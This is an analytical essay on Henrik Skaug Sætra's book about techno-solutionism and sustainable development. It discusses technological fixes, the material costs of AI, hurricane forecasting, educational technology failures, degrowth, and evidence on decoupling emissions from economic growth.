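# Henrik Skaug Sætra's "Technology and Sustainable Development" and the critique of techno-solutionism

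## The book's question and how it analyses technology

*Technology and Sustainable Development: The Promise and Pitfalls of Techno-Solutionism* collects 19 academic chapters on whether technology can solve social and environmental problems it helped to cause. The political scientist Henrik Skaug Sætra edited the book, which Routledge published in April 2023. It has 286 pages and is free to read online. Techno-solutionism is the idea that we can and should use technology to solve the problems we face, and arrange society to suit such solutions. Sætra is sceptical of this idea but not hostile to technology. The introduction credits technology with longer and healthier lives, and calls a blanket condemnation of it "close to absurd".

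Sætra wrote Chapters 1 and 2, which introduce the book's question and key concepts, and Chapters 18 and 19, which cover alternatives to growth and the book's conclusions. He and the sociologist Jo Ese wrote Chapter 5, about a browser add-on that labels social media accounts as friendly or hostile to trans people. In 2023, Nevala's podcast *Pondering AI* listed him as an associate professor and Head of the Digital Society at Østfold University College in Norway. The college paid for the open-access edition and employed nine of the 24 contributors. Sætra is now an associate professor in the University of Oslo's Department of Informatics, where he works on regenerative technologies. Part of the framework that the 2023 book applies to technology in general comes from his earlier book *AI for the Sustainable Development Goals* (2022).

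Most of the chapters are case studies. Two are about the environment (artificial intelligence and climate engineering), five are about social questions such as education, autism and gender, and seven are about law, economics and politics. Chapters 17 and 18 contain more radical criticism of sustainable development itself.

### From the technological fix to solutionism

Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the phrase "technological fix" in 1965, according to the historian Sean Johnston (2018) in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*. Weinberg meant it as praise. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) argued that social problems exist because many people behave in ways that harm society. Solving them requires persuading or forcing all those people to behave differently, which is slow and often fails. Solving a technological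 problem depends on far fewer decisions. He therefore asked whether engineers could get around some social problems by turning them into technical ones, without changing people's attitudes.

Weinberg's clearest example is birth control. The pill works only if a woman stays motivated every day, whereas an intrauterine device requires her to decide once. The device reduces the social part of the problem without removing it. Weinberg reasoned the same way about water shortages and road deaths. He preferred nuclear-powered desalination to campaigns to save water, and he thought safer cars would do more than lessons in careful driving. He even thought the hydrogen bomb was the nearest thing to a quick fix for war, because it relied on people's instinct for self-preservation and did not require them to become more tolerant.

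The closed streetcar is now the stock example of a techno-fix, but the example is older than Weinberg's phrase. Johnston (2018) recounts in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* that Howard Scott, the leader of an American movement called Technocracy Inc., used to tell the story in his speeches. Passengers rode on the outside platforms of open streetcars and fell off. Laws, policing and public education did little to stop them. Engineers then built cars without platforms, and the problem went away although nobody had become more careful. Sætra and Selinger (2024) point out in *Technological Remedies for Social Problems* that engineers had also designed the dangerous streetcar, which the story tends to leave out. On that reading, the example is a small case of the book's question in which technology did repair the harm it had caused.

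Weinberg conceded a good deal to his critics. He wrote that technological solutions tend to be "incomplete and metastable" and to replace one social problem with another, and that technology would "never replace social engineering". He thought it could still widen the options and buy time. The article that made techno-fixes famous therefore already contains much of the later case against them, and the remaining disagreement is largely about how often the extra time is worth the drawbacks.

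The writer Evgeny Morozov changed the tone with *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), which made "solutionism" a common term of criticism. Others had used the word since the 1950s. Morozov took it from architecture and urban planning and, as Sætra and Selinger relate, called it "unabashedly pejorative". Weinberg had wanted government laboratories to take on social problems, whereas Morozov was writing about Silicon Valley companies and mainly objected to how they define problems. Digital technology is good at removing inefficiency, ambiguity and secrecy, so its promoters tend to see these as the defects of social life. For example, a social network looks like the answer to hostility between groups if the problem is slow communication, but faster communication may not reduce hostility that has political and economic causes.

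Sætra's 2023 book draws on both Weinberg and Morozov. Its short definition of techno-solutionism, that we "can and should" use technology to solve our challenges, is close to Weinberg's, while the longer discussion follows Morozov in holding that solutionism alters how people perceive social phenomena. Sætra then distinguishes techno-solutionism from techno-optimism, the view that technology does or will do more good than bad on balance. Optimists need not act on that view, but techno-solutionists do, by reorganising society so that the technological solutions they have in mind will work. For example, a city government goes beyond optimism if it rebuilds its streets around driverless cars because it expects them to save lives.

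The book does not use the term techno-solutionism quite consistently. Chapter 2 allows that techno-solutionism and techno-optimism "might very well be appropriate approaches to take", but there both terms mean a basic belief that technology in general can contribute to good outcomes. This is a weaker notion than the one in Chapter 1, which includes the rearrangement of society. The concession matters for reading the book fairly, but it is easier to accept that such a belief may be appropriate than that a programme for rearranging society may be. In 2024, Sætra and the philosopher Evan Selinger redefined techno-solutionism in deliberately neutral terms.

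Covid-19 illustrates this scepticism in practice. Companies launched AI and Big Data tools to track infections and diagnose the disease, with what Sætra calls meagre successes. Vaccines were a very effective technological remedy, but they could not solve the problem of distribution by themselves. Rich countries were considering third and fourth doses when the poorest had hardly started vaccinating, and unchecked spread in some regions could produce new strains that threatened everyone.

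### Sustainable development and the UN's goals

The book assesses whether technology helps achieve sustainable development. It starts from the definition in *Our Common Future*, the 1987 report of a United Nations commission under Gro Harlem Brundtland, which describes sustainable development as development that meets present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. This definition puts humans at the centre. Nature matters in it only because people need resources and biological diversity, which Sætra contrasts with the view that nature has intrinsic value.

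The commission distinguished environmental, social and economic sustainability and insisted that they depend on one another. A government cannot manage the environment well while ignoring poverty, and it cannot deal with poverty without considering how the economy distributes what it produces. Anyone assessing whether a device that cuts emissions is sustainable must therefore also examine its social and economic effects.

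In 2015 the UN's members turned the concept into 17 Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), with 169 more specific targets, to be met by 2030. The goals replaced the eight Millennium Development Goals from 2000 and cover issues including poverty, hunger, health, education, gender equality, decent work, climate action and life on land. Governments have some latitude in interpreting them. Norway's government, for instance, takes "Zero hunger" to include obesity and malnutrition among the elderly.

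Sætra uses the SDGs because politicians and companies already do, and because they give authors who write about very different technologies a shared vocabulary. He does not accept them as a complete list of what matters. The UN document that contains them mentions democracy only once, outside the goals and targets. Some goals conflict with others, and the SDGs rest on assumptions about economic growth that later chapters dispute.

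### Four steps of analysis

The method Sætra criticises most is what he calls, following the organisational theorist Stephen Barley, isolationist analysis, which judges a technology only by its intended effect on one task and ignores its wider consequences. He thinks engineers and developers are prone to it because their work consists of making a technology do one particular thing. The historian Johnston (2020) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Future for Fixing*. He lists typical attributes of a technological fix, including a focus on an immediate, local issue at the expense of existing systems, and the identification of beneficiaries without enough attention to possible harms.

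The alternative is to study a socio-technical system, meaning a technology together with the people, institutions and other technologies it depends on and changes. The concepts in Chapter 2 amount to a four-step procedure for doing this, though Sætra does not set them out as numbered steps.

The analyst first asks what kind of change is under way. Barley, in *Work and Technological Change* (2020), distinguishes substitutional change, in which people do an existing task better, from infrastructural change, which alters the institutions, roles and power relations around the task. A robot that helps nurses lift patients could be mainly substitutional. If robots replace most human carers, the profession, the care home and people's ideas about when an old person should move into one may all change. Sætra's working assumption, which he does not demonstrate, is that purely substitutional change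 is rare. The assumption matters because an isolationist analysis would be adequate for a technology that only sped up one task.

Barley then describes the material side of technology as a stack. The bottom layer is extraction, which turns natural phenomena into raw materials. Refinement makes these fit for use in components, components combine into subsystems with a fairly narrow function, and connected subsystems form the platform on which the finished application runs. The layers also apply to software, where a component may be a system library rather than a physical part. An analyst who draws the stack has to count the iron mine and the petrochemical plant as part of the product, along with the working conditions there. The stack also shows that digital technology depends on physical materials, a point the book's chapter on AI and energy takes up.

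The third step separates effects on individuals (micro), groups (meso), and whole societies or economies (macro). The same technology can look good on one level and bad on another. It may help the people who own it, widen the gap between their group and others, and still strengthen the country's capacity for innovation. A single verdict or an average would hide these differences.

Finally, the analyst follows the effects from one SDG to others. Economic growth can raise emissions, and innovation can increase inequality when only some people have access to it. Measures against climate change (SDG 13) can damage habitats on land or at sea (SDGs 15 and 14). Sætra cites Nerini and colleagues (2019), who found that achieving the climate goal might undermine 12 of the other 16 goals.

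Marinelli, reviewing the book in *Prometheus* in 2023, thought that this framing makes the aggregate costs and effectiveness of a technological solution clear, but this seems too generous. The four steps produce a longer and more accurate list of effects, but they provide no common unit for adding them up and no rule for deciding which goal should take priority when goals conflict. They also apply only to the technology. Weinberg argued that a technological fix, despite its faults, often works better than trying to change people's behaviour. To answer him, an analyst would have to apply the same four steps to alternatives such as a campaign, a ban or a tax, which Chapter 2 does not call for.

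### Snowmobiles in Skolt Lapland

The book's best example of infrastructural change comes from *The Snowmobile Revolution* (1987) by the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt, a reindeer-herding community in Lapland. The herders at first saw the snowmobile as a substitution, simply a more effective tool for gathering their animals. But it allowed them to herd on a different scale and in different ways, and eventually changed the community's institutions, social relations and economy, as well as who held the wealth and who did the work.

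A stack for the snowmobile, which Sætra does not draw, would lead back to iron mining and oil extraction, because the machine has metal and plastic parts and burns petrol. A herder who relies on a snowmobile also relies on suppliers of fuel and spare parts far outside the community, so a rise in the price of either becomes a problem for reindeer herding.

Sætra then sorts the social effects into three levels. On the micro level, a herder's working life changes when he or she acquires a snowmobile. On the meso level, a group with more money and a suitable organisation can adopt snowmobiles sooner than its neighbours and gain a competitive advantage. On the macro level, Sætra imagines rapid growth, new demand for education, shifts in local business and unemployment that calls for some social response. He presents most of these effects as what an analyst might find, so they illustrate the method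 and should not count as further evidence about the Skolt.

The same effects bear on at least decent work and growth (SDG 8), education (SDG 4), inequality (SDG 10) and, because snowmobiles burn petrol, climate action (SDG 13). Growth and inequality may well rise together, so the snowmobile would look like a success in a report that covered only growth.

Pelto, however, was describing a change that had already happened. Herders who saw the first machines arrive had no such list. Sætra connects the case to Collingridge's dilemma, from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which holds that a technology is easy to control while it is new and its effects are unknown, but hard to control once they are known. The dilemma applies to the four steps as much as to regulation. An analyst who applies them to a technology in its first years must guess most of the answers, including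 the answer to the first question, whether the change is substitutional at all. Sætra points here to the precautionary principle, the rule that uncertainty about serious harm is no reason to delay guarding against it.

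## What the case studies show about AI and other technologies

In Chapter 3, the book's first case study, the communication scholar Benedetta Brevini writes about artificial intelligence and the climate. She argues that AI is a material system made up of machines and infrastructure as well as data and algorithms, and that it uses energy and scarce resources from mining to disposal. She thinks people who promote AI as a remedy for climate change usually leave out this energy and resource use.

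### The material costs of AI

Brevini follows AI along its supply chain. Companies mine the metals and minerals that go into the hardware. Developers use a lot of electricity to train their models and run them in data centres, which also need large amounts of cooling water. This demand for water is a serious problem in parts of the United States and Australia that have had years of drought. Discarded devices become electronic waste, much of which rich countries ship to poorer ones. Brevini also notes that AI companies sell their services to oil and gas firms, which use them to find and extract more fossil fuel. Measurements of AI's own electricity use leave out this effect.

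Brevini's figures come from sources published between 2015 and 2022, and most of them cover far more than AI. The European Commission estimated in 2022 that information and communications technology (ICT) accounted for 5–9% of global electricity use and around 3% of greenhouse gas emissions. ICT includes consumer devices, networks and cryptocurrencies. For data centres alone, Brevini cites a figure of 200 terawatt hours of electricity a year from a 2018 article.

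Some of her figures are weaker evidence than they appear. She puts the energy use of cloud computing in the same range as the national totals of Japan and India, but Japan alone uses several times 200 terawatt hours of electricity a year. She cites Strubell and colleagues (2019) for the claim that training a common language model can emit 284 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, five times the lifetime emissions of an average American car. That estimate was for an automated search through many possible model designs, while an ordinary training run in the same paper emitted far less. Her evidence on minerals is a projection that EU demand for lithium will grow by 3,500% by 2050, but that demand is mainly for batteries, most of which will go into cars.

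AI's environmental impact has nevertheless grown since she wrote. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and projected that they would use about 945 by 2030. It put the emissions from this electricity at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. These totals include ordinary computing, such as email and video, but the agency considers AI the most important reason for the expected growth.

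Marinelli cites estimates from 2023 for AI alone. Training a model like those behind ChatGPT took up to 10 gigawatt hours, about as much as 1,000 American homes use in a year, and answering users' questions took about 1 gigawatt hour a day. On those numbers, a popular model uses as much electricity in ten days of operation as it did in training, so figures for training alone leave out most of the electricity used. A year of answering questions would still have come to only about 0.1% of what all data centres used in 2024. Use has grown a great deal since 2023, and the estimate covers only one company's service, but it shows how misleading it is to treat the footprint of all computing as the footprint of AI.

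Brevini wants governments to require green certification for data centres, aimed at zero emissions, and a carbon label that tells buyers about a device's raw materials, emissions and recycling options. She would also make manufacturers supply spare parts so that devices last longer, and ban products that need too much data and energy. Marinelli points out technical options too, such as compressing a trained model, which may cut the carbon footprint of running it by a factor of four. Much of the appeal is that a company can do this on its own. But compression lowers total emissions only if use grows by a smaller factor, so it does not replace the rules that Brevini proposes.

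Brevini is less thorough about AI's benefits. She lists several, including drones that map forests and measure how much carbon the trees hold, and models that project future stream flow in a dry region of northern China. But when she mentions that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used machine learning to cool data centres more efficiently, she replies only that machine learning itself consumes a lot of energy. The DeepMind article she cites reports a 40% cut in the cooling bill, and she does not compare that saving with the energy used to achieve it. *The Problem of Sustainable AI* draws on the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe's distinction between AI for sustainability and the sustainability of AI, and Brevini's chapter is mostly about the sustainability of AI.

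### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasting is a strong current example of AI for sustainability. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. In August 2026, *Nature* published a Google DeepMind model whose three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), the center ranks it among its best tools. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), Michael Lowry compared the model with the center's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September. The model predicted storm paths more accurately, by up to 30% at five days, and storm strength about as well.

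The model is newer than Sætra's book, so this application of his four steps is not his own. The change so far looks mainly substitutional, since human forecasters do the same job with a better tool. It would become infrastructural if weather services let their older models and related skills lapse and came to depend on a private company for warnings.

An AI weather forecast depends on mines, chip factories and data centres. It also depends on observations from satellites, aircraft and weather stations, many of which governments pay for. A government that cut their funding because AI had made forecasting cheap would reduce the observations the model needs.

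The effects probably differ between levels. A family with a car and somewhere to go can use an extra day of warning to leave, but a family without either may gain much less. Among groups, towns with good emergency services will benefit more than towns without them. For a whole country, better forecasts can save lives and avoid needless evacuations.

The last step is to follow the effects across the SDGs. One target under the climate goal (SDG 13) is to make countries more resilient to climate-related hazards, and better forecasts clearly serve it. They also make cities safer (SDG 11). They do not reduce emissions, and the computers add some, though the total electricity use of data centres is little help in estimating how much one forecast uses. The case for this use of AI still seems strong after the wider analysis, which is useful for identifying what could go wrong, such as dependence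 on one supplier or warnings that people cannot act on.

### Counting the targets that AI helps

Researchers have tried to add up such effects for all of AI. In *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2019) looked for published evidence that AI could help or hinder each of the 169 SDG targets, then settled the answers by consensus among themselves. They found that AI could help with 128 targets and hinder 58. The published version raised these numbers to 134 and 59. Since those add up to 193, at least 24 targets must be on both lists.

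Sætra (2021), in *AI in Context and the Sustainable Development Goals*, objected that such a count treats AI as a simple tool and ignores the economic and political system around it. A target counts as helped if AI helps with it in one place, even if AI does harm on a larger scale. A few companies and countries control most of the data and computing power that AI needs, so a gain for one region can widen the gap between it and the rest of the world.

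Poverty (SDG 1) is a good example of the disagreement. Vinuesa and colleagues found that AI could help with every target under this goal and hinder 43% of them. Sætra replies that nearly all the help is indirect. AI is supposed to reduce poverty by increasing economic growth, which belongs to SDG 8, so Vinuesa and colleagues count the same effect under two goals. Growth can also increase relative poverty if it mainly benefits people who are already rich.

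He therefore separates direct from indirect effects and sorts the goals into five groups. The first group contains growth and decent work (SDG 8) and industry, innovation and infrastructure (SDG 9), because AI affects them strongly and they affect most of the other goals. This describes AI's influence on development better, but it is harder to check because the groups rest on one author's judgement. With Vinuesa and colleagues' approach, a reader can look up the evidence they found for a particular target. Sætra accepts that both approaches are necessary, since nobody can find empirical evidence for every indirect long-term effect.

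Vinuesa and colleagues also qualified their headline numbers. They warned that self-interest probably biases AI researchers and companies towards publishing positive results, and that discovering harms may require longer studies. Many of the studies they found took place in laboratories, with prototypes or limited data. Very few dealt with problems in countries without strong AI research.

More recent evidence suggests a large gap between what AI could do and what people use it for. Vinuesa and colleagues found in their first version that AI could help with 93% of the environmental targets. *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people and their impact on achieving sustainable development goals*, a systematic review from 2026, looked at uses that people had adopted. It linked 44.4% of them directly to industry, innovation and infrastructure and 27.2% to health, but only 0.6% to climate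 action and none to clean water, clean energy or poverty. The review also relies on counting, which gives it some of the same faults as the earlier study. For example, a hurricane model that protects millions of people would count the same as an app that hardly anyone needs. But the review undermines the assumption that people will use AI for a goal because they could.

### Computers for poor schools

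Education has a longer record of such disappointments. Neil Selwyn, who has studied digital education for 25 years, reviews it in Chapter 6. In the late 1990s, the "Hole in the Wall" project put unattended computer kiosks in some of the poorest communities in India, on the theory that children would teach themselves. Its founder called the results "nothing short of miraculous" and won a $1 million TED prize. Mark Warschauer, an independent researcher, reported in 2003 that the communities had found this approach, called "minimally invasive education," barely effective.

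One Laptop per Child, which began at MIT, tried something similar in the 2000s with cheap, rugged laptops for children in sub-Saharan Africa and South America. Selwyn writes that observers soon judged it a comprehensive failure. In the 2010s, universities and companies promoted massive open online courses as free higher education for everyone, but the courses mostly helped people who were already well educated and had good equipment and time to study.

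The technology worked in all three cases, in that the computers ran and the lectures were online. Selwyn's explanation is that the designers misunderstood the problem. He borrows Christo Sims's phrase "tunnel vision" for the habit of noticing only the parts of education that fit the tool one is building. A laptop can give a child access to information but not a teacher, a quiet place to work or a reason to stay in school. Marinelli interprets the kiosks similarly, blaming the lack of institutional support.

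This is good evidence against the idea that access to a computer is enough. It is weaker evidence against educational technology in general, because Selwyn chose well-known failures and reports observers' judgments without test results or comparison groups. He does not reject technology, and would keep digital tools that people can repair, reuse and adapt locally. When schools closed during the pandemic, teachers in many poorer countries turned to radio, television, basic phones and paper, and he thinks richer countries could learn from this.

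### Labelling accounts on social media

The users of Shinigami Eyes, by contrast, chose the technology themselves. In Chapter 5, Sætra and Ese examine this free browser add-on, which colours the names of social media accounts green if it classes them as friendly to trans people and red if hostile. An anonymous developer, who identifies as trans, made it for people who want to know whom they can safely talk to. The developer started with manual labels and some machine learning, and users can submit their own labels.

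In June 2022, Norway's data protection authority banned the add-on from processing personal data, after a complaint from a Norwegian whom the add-on had marked as hostile. The authority accepted that protecting people from harm was a legitimate interest, but decided that the possible damage to those labelled was more important. They could lose friends or a job, and nobody told them they had been labelled, or why.

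Sætra and Ese defend the tool's purpose against critics who feared it would close down open debate. They argue that social media was never an open forum in which only arguments counted, and that harassment already drives trans people out of it. A tool that makes trans people feel safe enough to stay could therefore make debate more inclusive. Sætra and Ese concede that people should be able to learn why they were labelled and appeal, and think a registered organisation could arrange this. Where interests still conflict, they side with the more vulnerable group.

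Sætra and Ese's argument is mainly ethical. They cite one account of a user who found the add-on helpful, but they did not survey users or measure how many labels were correct, so the chapter cannot show that the tool achieved its purpose. Marinelli's objections include the risk that people who avoid opponents will end up in an echo chamber, and the creator's great influence over whom a whole community trusts. Sætra and Ese had already answered the first objection by citing research that suggests fears of echo chambers are exaggerated.

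Marinelli's most useful objection is that the chapter does not discuss the trade-off between missing hostile accounts and wrongly flagging others. Sensitivity is the share of hostile accounts that a classifier catches, and specificity is the share of other accounts that it correctly leaves alone. Adjusting a classifier to improve one usually worsens the other. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 accounts are hostile, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It correctly flags 90 hostile accounts but also flags 495 of the other 9,900, so about 85% of its red labels are wrong. Human checking would reduce these errors, but the example shows why an appeals process matters even if the classifier seems accurate.

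Marinelli also found in 2023 that the developer had not updated the code for several years and that the add-on no longer worked with the latest browsers. Another developer had begun a successor that used more machine learning. Sætra and Ese had noted that one person, or very few, seemed to maintain the original. If a volunteer stops maintaining such a tool, a vulnerable group that relies on it can lose its protection.

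### Data for rivers and farms

Imad Antoine Ibrahim's two cases in Chapter 14 are about larger institutions. Countries that share a river need to know how much water there is, how clean it is and what their neighbours plan to do with it. Satellites, monitoring stations and machine learning can produce much of this information quickly. Ibrahim argues that the main obstacle is political, because governments sometimes protect their bargaining position by withholding data they already have.

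Better technology does not remove this motive. If one country analyses the data alone, its neighbours may reject results that would leave them with less water. If each country uses its own data, they may reach different conclusions and have no agreed way to choose between them. Ibrahim suggests agreements for each river basin covering shared databases and their funding, and asks whether a neutral third party should process the data.

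In farming, the conflict is between farmers and the companies that sell them digital services. Sensors, drones and data analysis can raise yields and reduce tiring work. But the companies write long contracts that are hard to leave, and they hold detailed data about each farm. A farmer may not know who else sees this data or whether the company offers a neighbour better terms. Ibrahim concludes that governments must intervene. He cites an EU code of conduct from 2018 and a set of principles from the American Farm Bureau Federation as new laws, but both are voluntary, so they are poor examples of the state intervention he wants.

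Ibrahim shows convincingly that data systems cannot settle a dispute over water or bargaining power. His broader claim that politics is decisive goes further than his evidence, because he does not compare rivers where governments share data with rivers where they do not. Politics may also be necessary but not sufficient. Two governments that trust each other still need accurate measurements, and the technology could then make a real difference.

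### Symptoms and root causes

In Chapter 19, Sætra draws the general lesson from the case studies that technology "tends to address symptoms and rarely the root causes" of problems, and is often one of the root causes itself. Several cases fit this description. Shinigami Eyes hides some of the hostility that social media platforms helped to spread, but does not make anyone less hostile. Laptops did not remove the poverty that keeps children from learning. Hurricane forecasts help people avoid storms but do not slow ocean warming.

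However, the cases cannot show how often this happens, because the book's contributors chose them rather than sampling from all technological remedies. A book with chapters on sewers, smoke alarms and contraception might have reached a more favourable conclusion. Most of the chapters are also conceptual, and Brevini, Selwyn, Ibrahim, and Sætra and Ese all work from existing literature and documents.

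Root causes are also hard to define, because almost any remedy will seem superficial to someone who traces the causes back far enough. The Covid-19 vaccines, which did far more than the AI tools developed to fight the disease, are an example. They deal with the cause of severe illness by preparing the immune system before the virus arrives, but they treat only a symptom if the problem is that poor countries have weak health systems and little bargaining power.

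A remedy that only treats symptoms can still be worth having. People on a hurricane-prone coast need a warning this year, whatever governments do about emissions, and a trans person who faces abuse online needs protection before attitudes change. A stronger objection would be that such remedies make people less willing to deal with the cause. That may well be true of some technologies, but none of these four chapters measures this effect.

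## Economic growth and political control of technology

In Chapter 18, Sætra discusses the pursuit of economic growth, a possible root cause that most of the case studies leave aside. UN members wrote growth into the SDGs. Under target 8.1, the economies of the least developed countries should grow by at least 7% a year, which would double them in about ten years, and other countries should keep growing as their circumstances allow. Technology is meant to produce this growth (target 8.2) and to help countries use resources efficiently enough to "decouple economic growth from environmental degradation" (target 8.4).

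The chapter's argument depends on whether technology can separate economic growth from environmental damage. If it cannot, even excellent technology serves a mistaken goal. Sætra infers that societies could choose other goals, and that other kinds of technology could serve them. He gives no figures on whether growth is being separated from environmental damage, and relies mainly on writers who think endless growth is impossible on a finite planet.

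Many of these writers support degrowth, the view that rich societies should stop pursuing economic growth and use fewer resources. The economist Serge Latouche compares the present economy to a fast car with no driver, reverse gear or brakes. But he admits that if a society built around growth simply shrinks, unemployment rises and health care and education suffer. Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth* (1972), argues that growth is the only effective way modern societies have found to deal with poverty, unemployment and pensions. Supporters of degrowth therefore need another way to deal with all three.

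Degrowth is a proposal for rich societies, and the ecological thinkers Sætra follows accept growth where people lack basic necessities. This narrows their disagreement with the SDGs. They could accept the 7% growth target for the poorest countries and still object to further growth in Norway or the United States, for which the SDGs set no figure.

### Soft and hard technology

Sætra takes his alternative from Arne Næss, the Norwegian philosopher who founded deep ecology. Deep ecologists hold that nonhuman life has value whether or not people can use it. Næss also believed that nonhuman life could flourish only if the human population became substantially smaller. Sætra reports this view but looks for a path that avoids drastic cuts in population. He mainly wants Næss's distinction between soft technology, which is local, understandable and ecologically responsible, and hard technology, which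 is large, complex and growth-oriented. Næss had the contrast from the alternative technology movement of the 1970s, whose members were interested in renewable energy, organic food and small local infrastructure. The book's table includes these items:

| Hard technology | Soft technology |
|---|---|
| Limited lifespan | Unlimited lifespan |
| Oriented to mass society | Oriented to local society |
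| Alienated from nature | Integrated in nature |
| Growth-oriented | Stable |
| Too complicated for the public to understand | Understandable by the public |

Næss thought the list should emphasize diversity more. If each district develops tools for its own conditions, people try out more ideas, some of which may be useful elsewhere.

A single technology can fall on different sides of the table in different rows. A rooftop solar panel produces electricity locally, without fuel, and a household can own it. But it comes from a huge factory, wears out after a few decades, and few of its owners could explain how it works. The alternative technology movement wanted renewable energy, and the version that became cheap is hard technology on several rows. The distinction is more useful as a list of questions about a technology than as a way of sorting technologies into two groups.

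Næss also argued that a poor country cannot import hard technology and keep the rest of its culture unchanged. Machines require other machines, trained specialists and particular habits of work, so each import makes the next more likely and the country more dependent on its suppliers. He called this the "domino hypothesis". The Skolt herders' experience with snowmobiles fits it well, but one community's history is not enough to show that the same thing happens everywhere. Næss also tends to write as if cultural change were always a loss, which it need not be.

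### Determinism and control

The domino hypothesis comes close to technological determinism, the view that the properties of technology fix the course of history. Sætra accepts that technology is not neutral, since tools affect how people see problems, but he rejects determinism. He argues that technology could have made past growth possible without causing it, and that people influence which inventions a society promotes and develops. He also argues, on practical grounds, that people can hope to deal with social and environmental problems together only if they believe they can control technology. This is a reason to look for means of control, but it is not evidence that they will work.

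Sætra can hold both views if a society still has a choice before it adopts a technology, or between versions of it. Early decisions are then very important, but under Collingridge's dilemma people make them when they know the least. The Brundtland commission wanted national and international bodies to assess new technologies before they were widely used. Sætra also cites Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, who objects when designers excuse themselves by calling consequences "unanticipated", since everyone knows that technologies have wider effects.

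Soft technology offers a partial way out of the dilemma, although Sætra does not make the connection. A village can alter or remove a small water mill if it harms the river, but a country whose factories and homes all depend on one large dam has far fewer options by the time it discovers the harm. This argument for small, adaptable technology should appeal even to people who do not share Næss's view of nature.

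Sætra uses two terms for the attitude he recommends, "methodological luddism" and "technorealism". Methodological luddism, which he takes from the political theorist Langdon Winner, means checking inflated promises realistically and treating the adoption of a technology as a political decision. It does not mean rejecting technology, although it is named after the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Technorealism comes from a 1998 statement about information technology. Sætra suggests widening it into "a control-focused and skeptical approach to technology" in general, but neither term specifies which technologies a government should refuse.

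Sætra takes most of his remedies from Næss. One is counter-expertise, meaning engineers and economists who can check what official experts tell the public, and journalists willing to report their findings. For example, if a company offers a town a system for managing its water supply, an independent engineer could find out whether the town could change supplier later. The town would also need economists, because Næss thought economic arguments usually decide technical disputes. Technical education should teach engineers to consider people as well as costs and performance. Democratic institutions also need more competence to control technology, and a different relationship with the public agencies that pursue technical goals. The proposals are sensible, but Sætra does not say who would pay the counter-experts or what should happen when experts on both sides have good arguments.

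### The case for innovation

Harald Borgebund defends capitalist innovation in Chapter 12 of the same book. He starts from the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea of creative destruction, in which companies compete by developing new products and methods that replace the old ones. Mobile phones replaced landlines in most homes this way, and cleaner energy could replace oil and gas. Schumpeter expected socialism to replace capitalism, but Western countries instead added welfare states to capitalism after the Second World War, and living standards rose. Borgebund concludes that capitalism is adaptable and that it is hard to name another system that would produce as much innovation.

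Solar power strengthens his case. Marinelli, reviewing the book, cites US figures from 2021 showing that since 2010 the cost of solar systems had fallen by 64% for homes, 69% for commercial roofs and 82% for large power plants. If a company builds a solar farm because it is cheaper than a coal plant, neither the company nor its customers need new values. This is Weinberg's argument for technological fixes. Solar power is also a counterexample to Sætra's complaint that technology treats symptoms, because it replaces some of the burning of fossil fuels, the main direct cause of global warming. Its success is only partly due to the market, though, since governments subsidised solar power for years while it was expensive.

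The Breakthrough Institute's *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* (2015), which has 18 authors, goes further than Borgebund. It proposes that people farm, produce energy and live more intensively so that they leave more land to nature. This is almost the reverse of Næss's plan to integrate technology into nature. Barry Brook, a co-author, points out that large parts of North America and Europe have returned to forest because better yields allowed farmers to abandon poor land. He also acknowledges that technology has in many cases made people's practices more destructive.

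The manifesto expressed doubt that most renewables could supply enough energy, and critics writing for the World Economic Forum (2015) objected that this ruled out wind power. According to the Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026), renewables accounted for 99% of the growth in the world's electricity supply in 2025. This growth supports the manifesto's general faith in technology more than its judgment about which technologies would succeed.

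John Danaher defends techno-optimism more carefully in *Techno-Optimism* (2022). He argues that a techno-optimist has to defend claims about the facts, what is valuable, whether the good outweighs the bad, and technology's part in this. Danaher thinks strong versions fail, but a modest version that depends on human agency may survive. On this view, if a good future is possible and people can help bring it about, believing in it may encourage them to do the necessary work.

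Sætra could accept most of this, because Danaher does not assume that technology is enough. Borgebund's position is also closer to Sætra's than it first seems. Borgebund writes that capitalism largely ignores future generations, since few investors look more than two or three decades ahead. Creative destruction may also take decades or centuries, and by then climate change could have done irreversible damage. He therefore wants governments to act together as well, and calls capitalism "fickle and unreliable". The remaining disagreement is mainly about growth, on which there is now a good deal of evidence.

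### Growing economies and falling emissions

Decoupling is absolute when emissions fall while the economy grows, and relative when emissions still rise but more slowly than the economy. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) reports that 40 economies significantly reduced their fossil carbon dioxide emissions while growing in 2016–2025, up from 22 in 2006–2015. The 40 economies produce 26% of the world's fossil emissions.

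Moving factories abroad does not fully explain these countries' decoupling. *10 Years Post-Paris* (2025), by the British think tank ECIU, includes the emissions from making imported goods and still finds absolute decoupling in 43 countries in 2015–2023. Its headline figure, that 92% of the world economy has decoupled, is less impressive because countries whose emissions rose account for about half of that share.

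So growth and lower emissions are compatible, at least for carbon dioxide and in many countries, but global emissions have not begun a lasting fall. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil emissions will fall by 0.4% this year, with oil down 1.9%, probably because of the conflict in Iran. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%. Total emissions, which include deforestation and peat fires, will probably reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that growing energy demand would otherwise add, and they would have to offset more than the full amount for emissions to keep falling.

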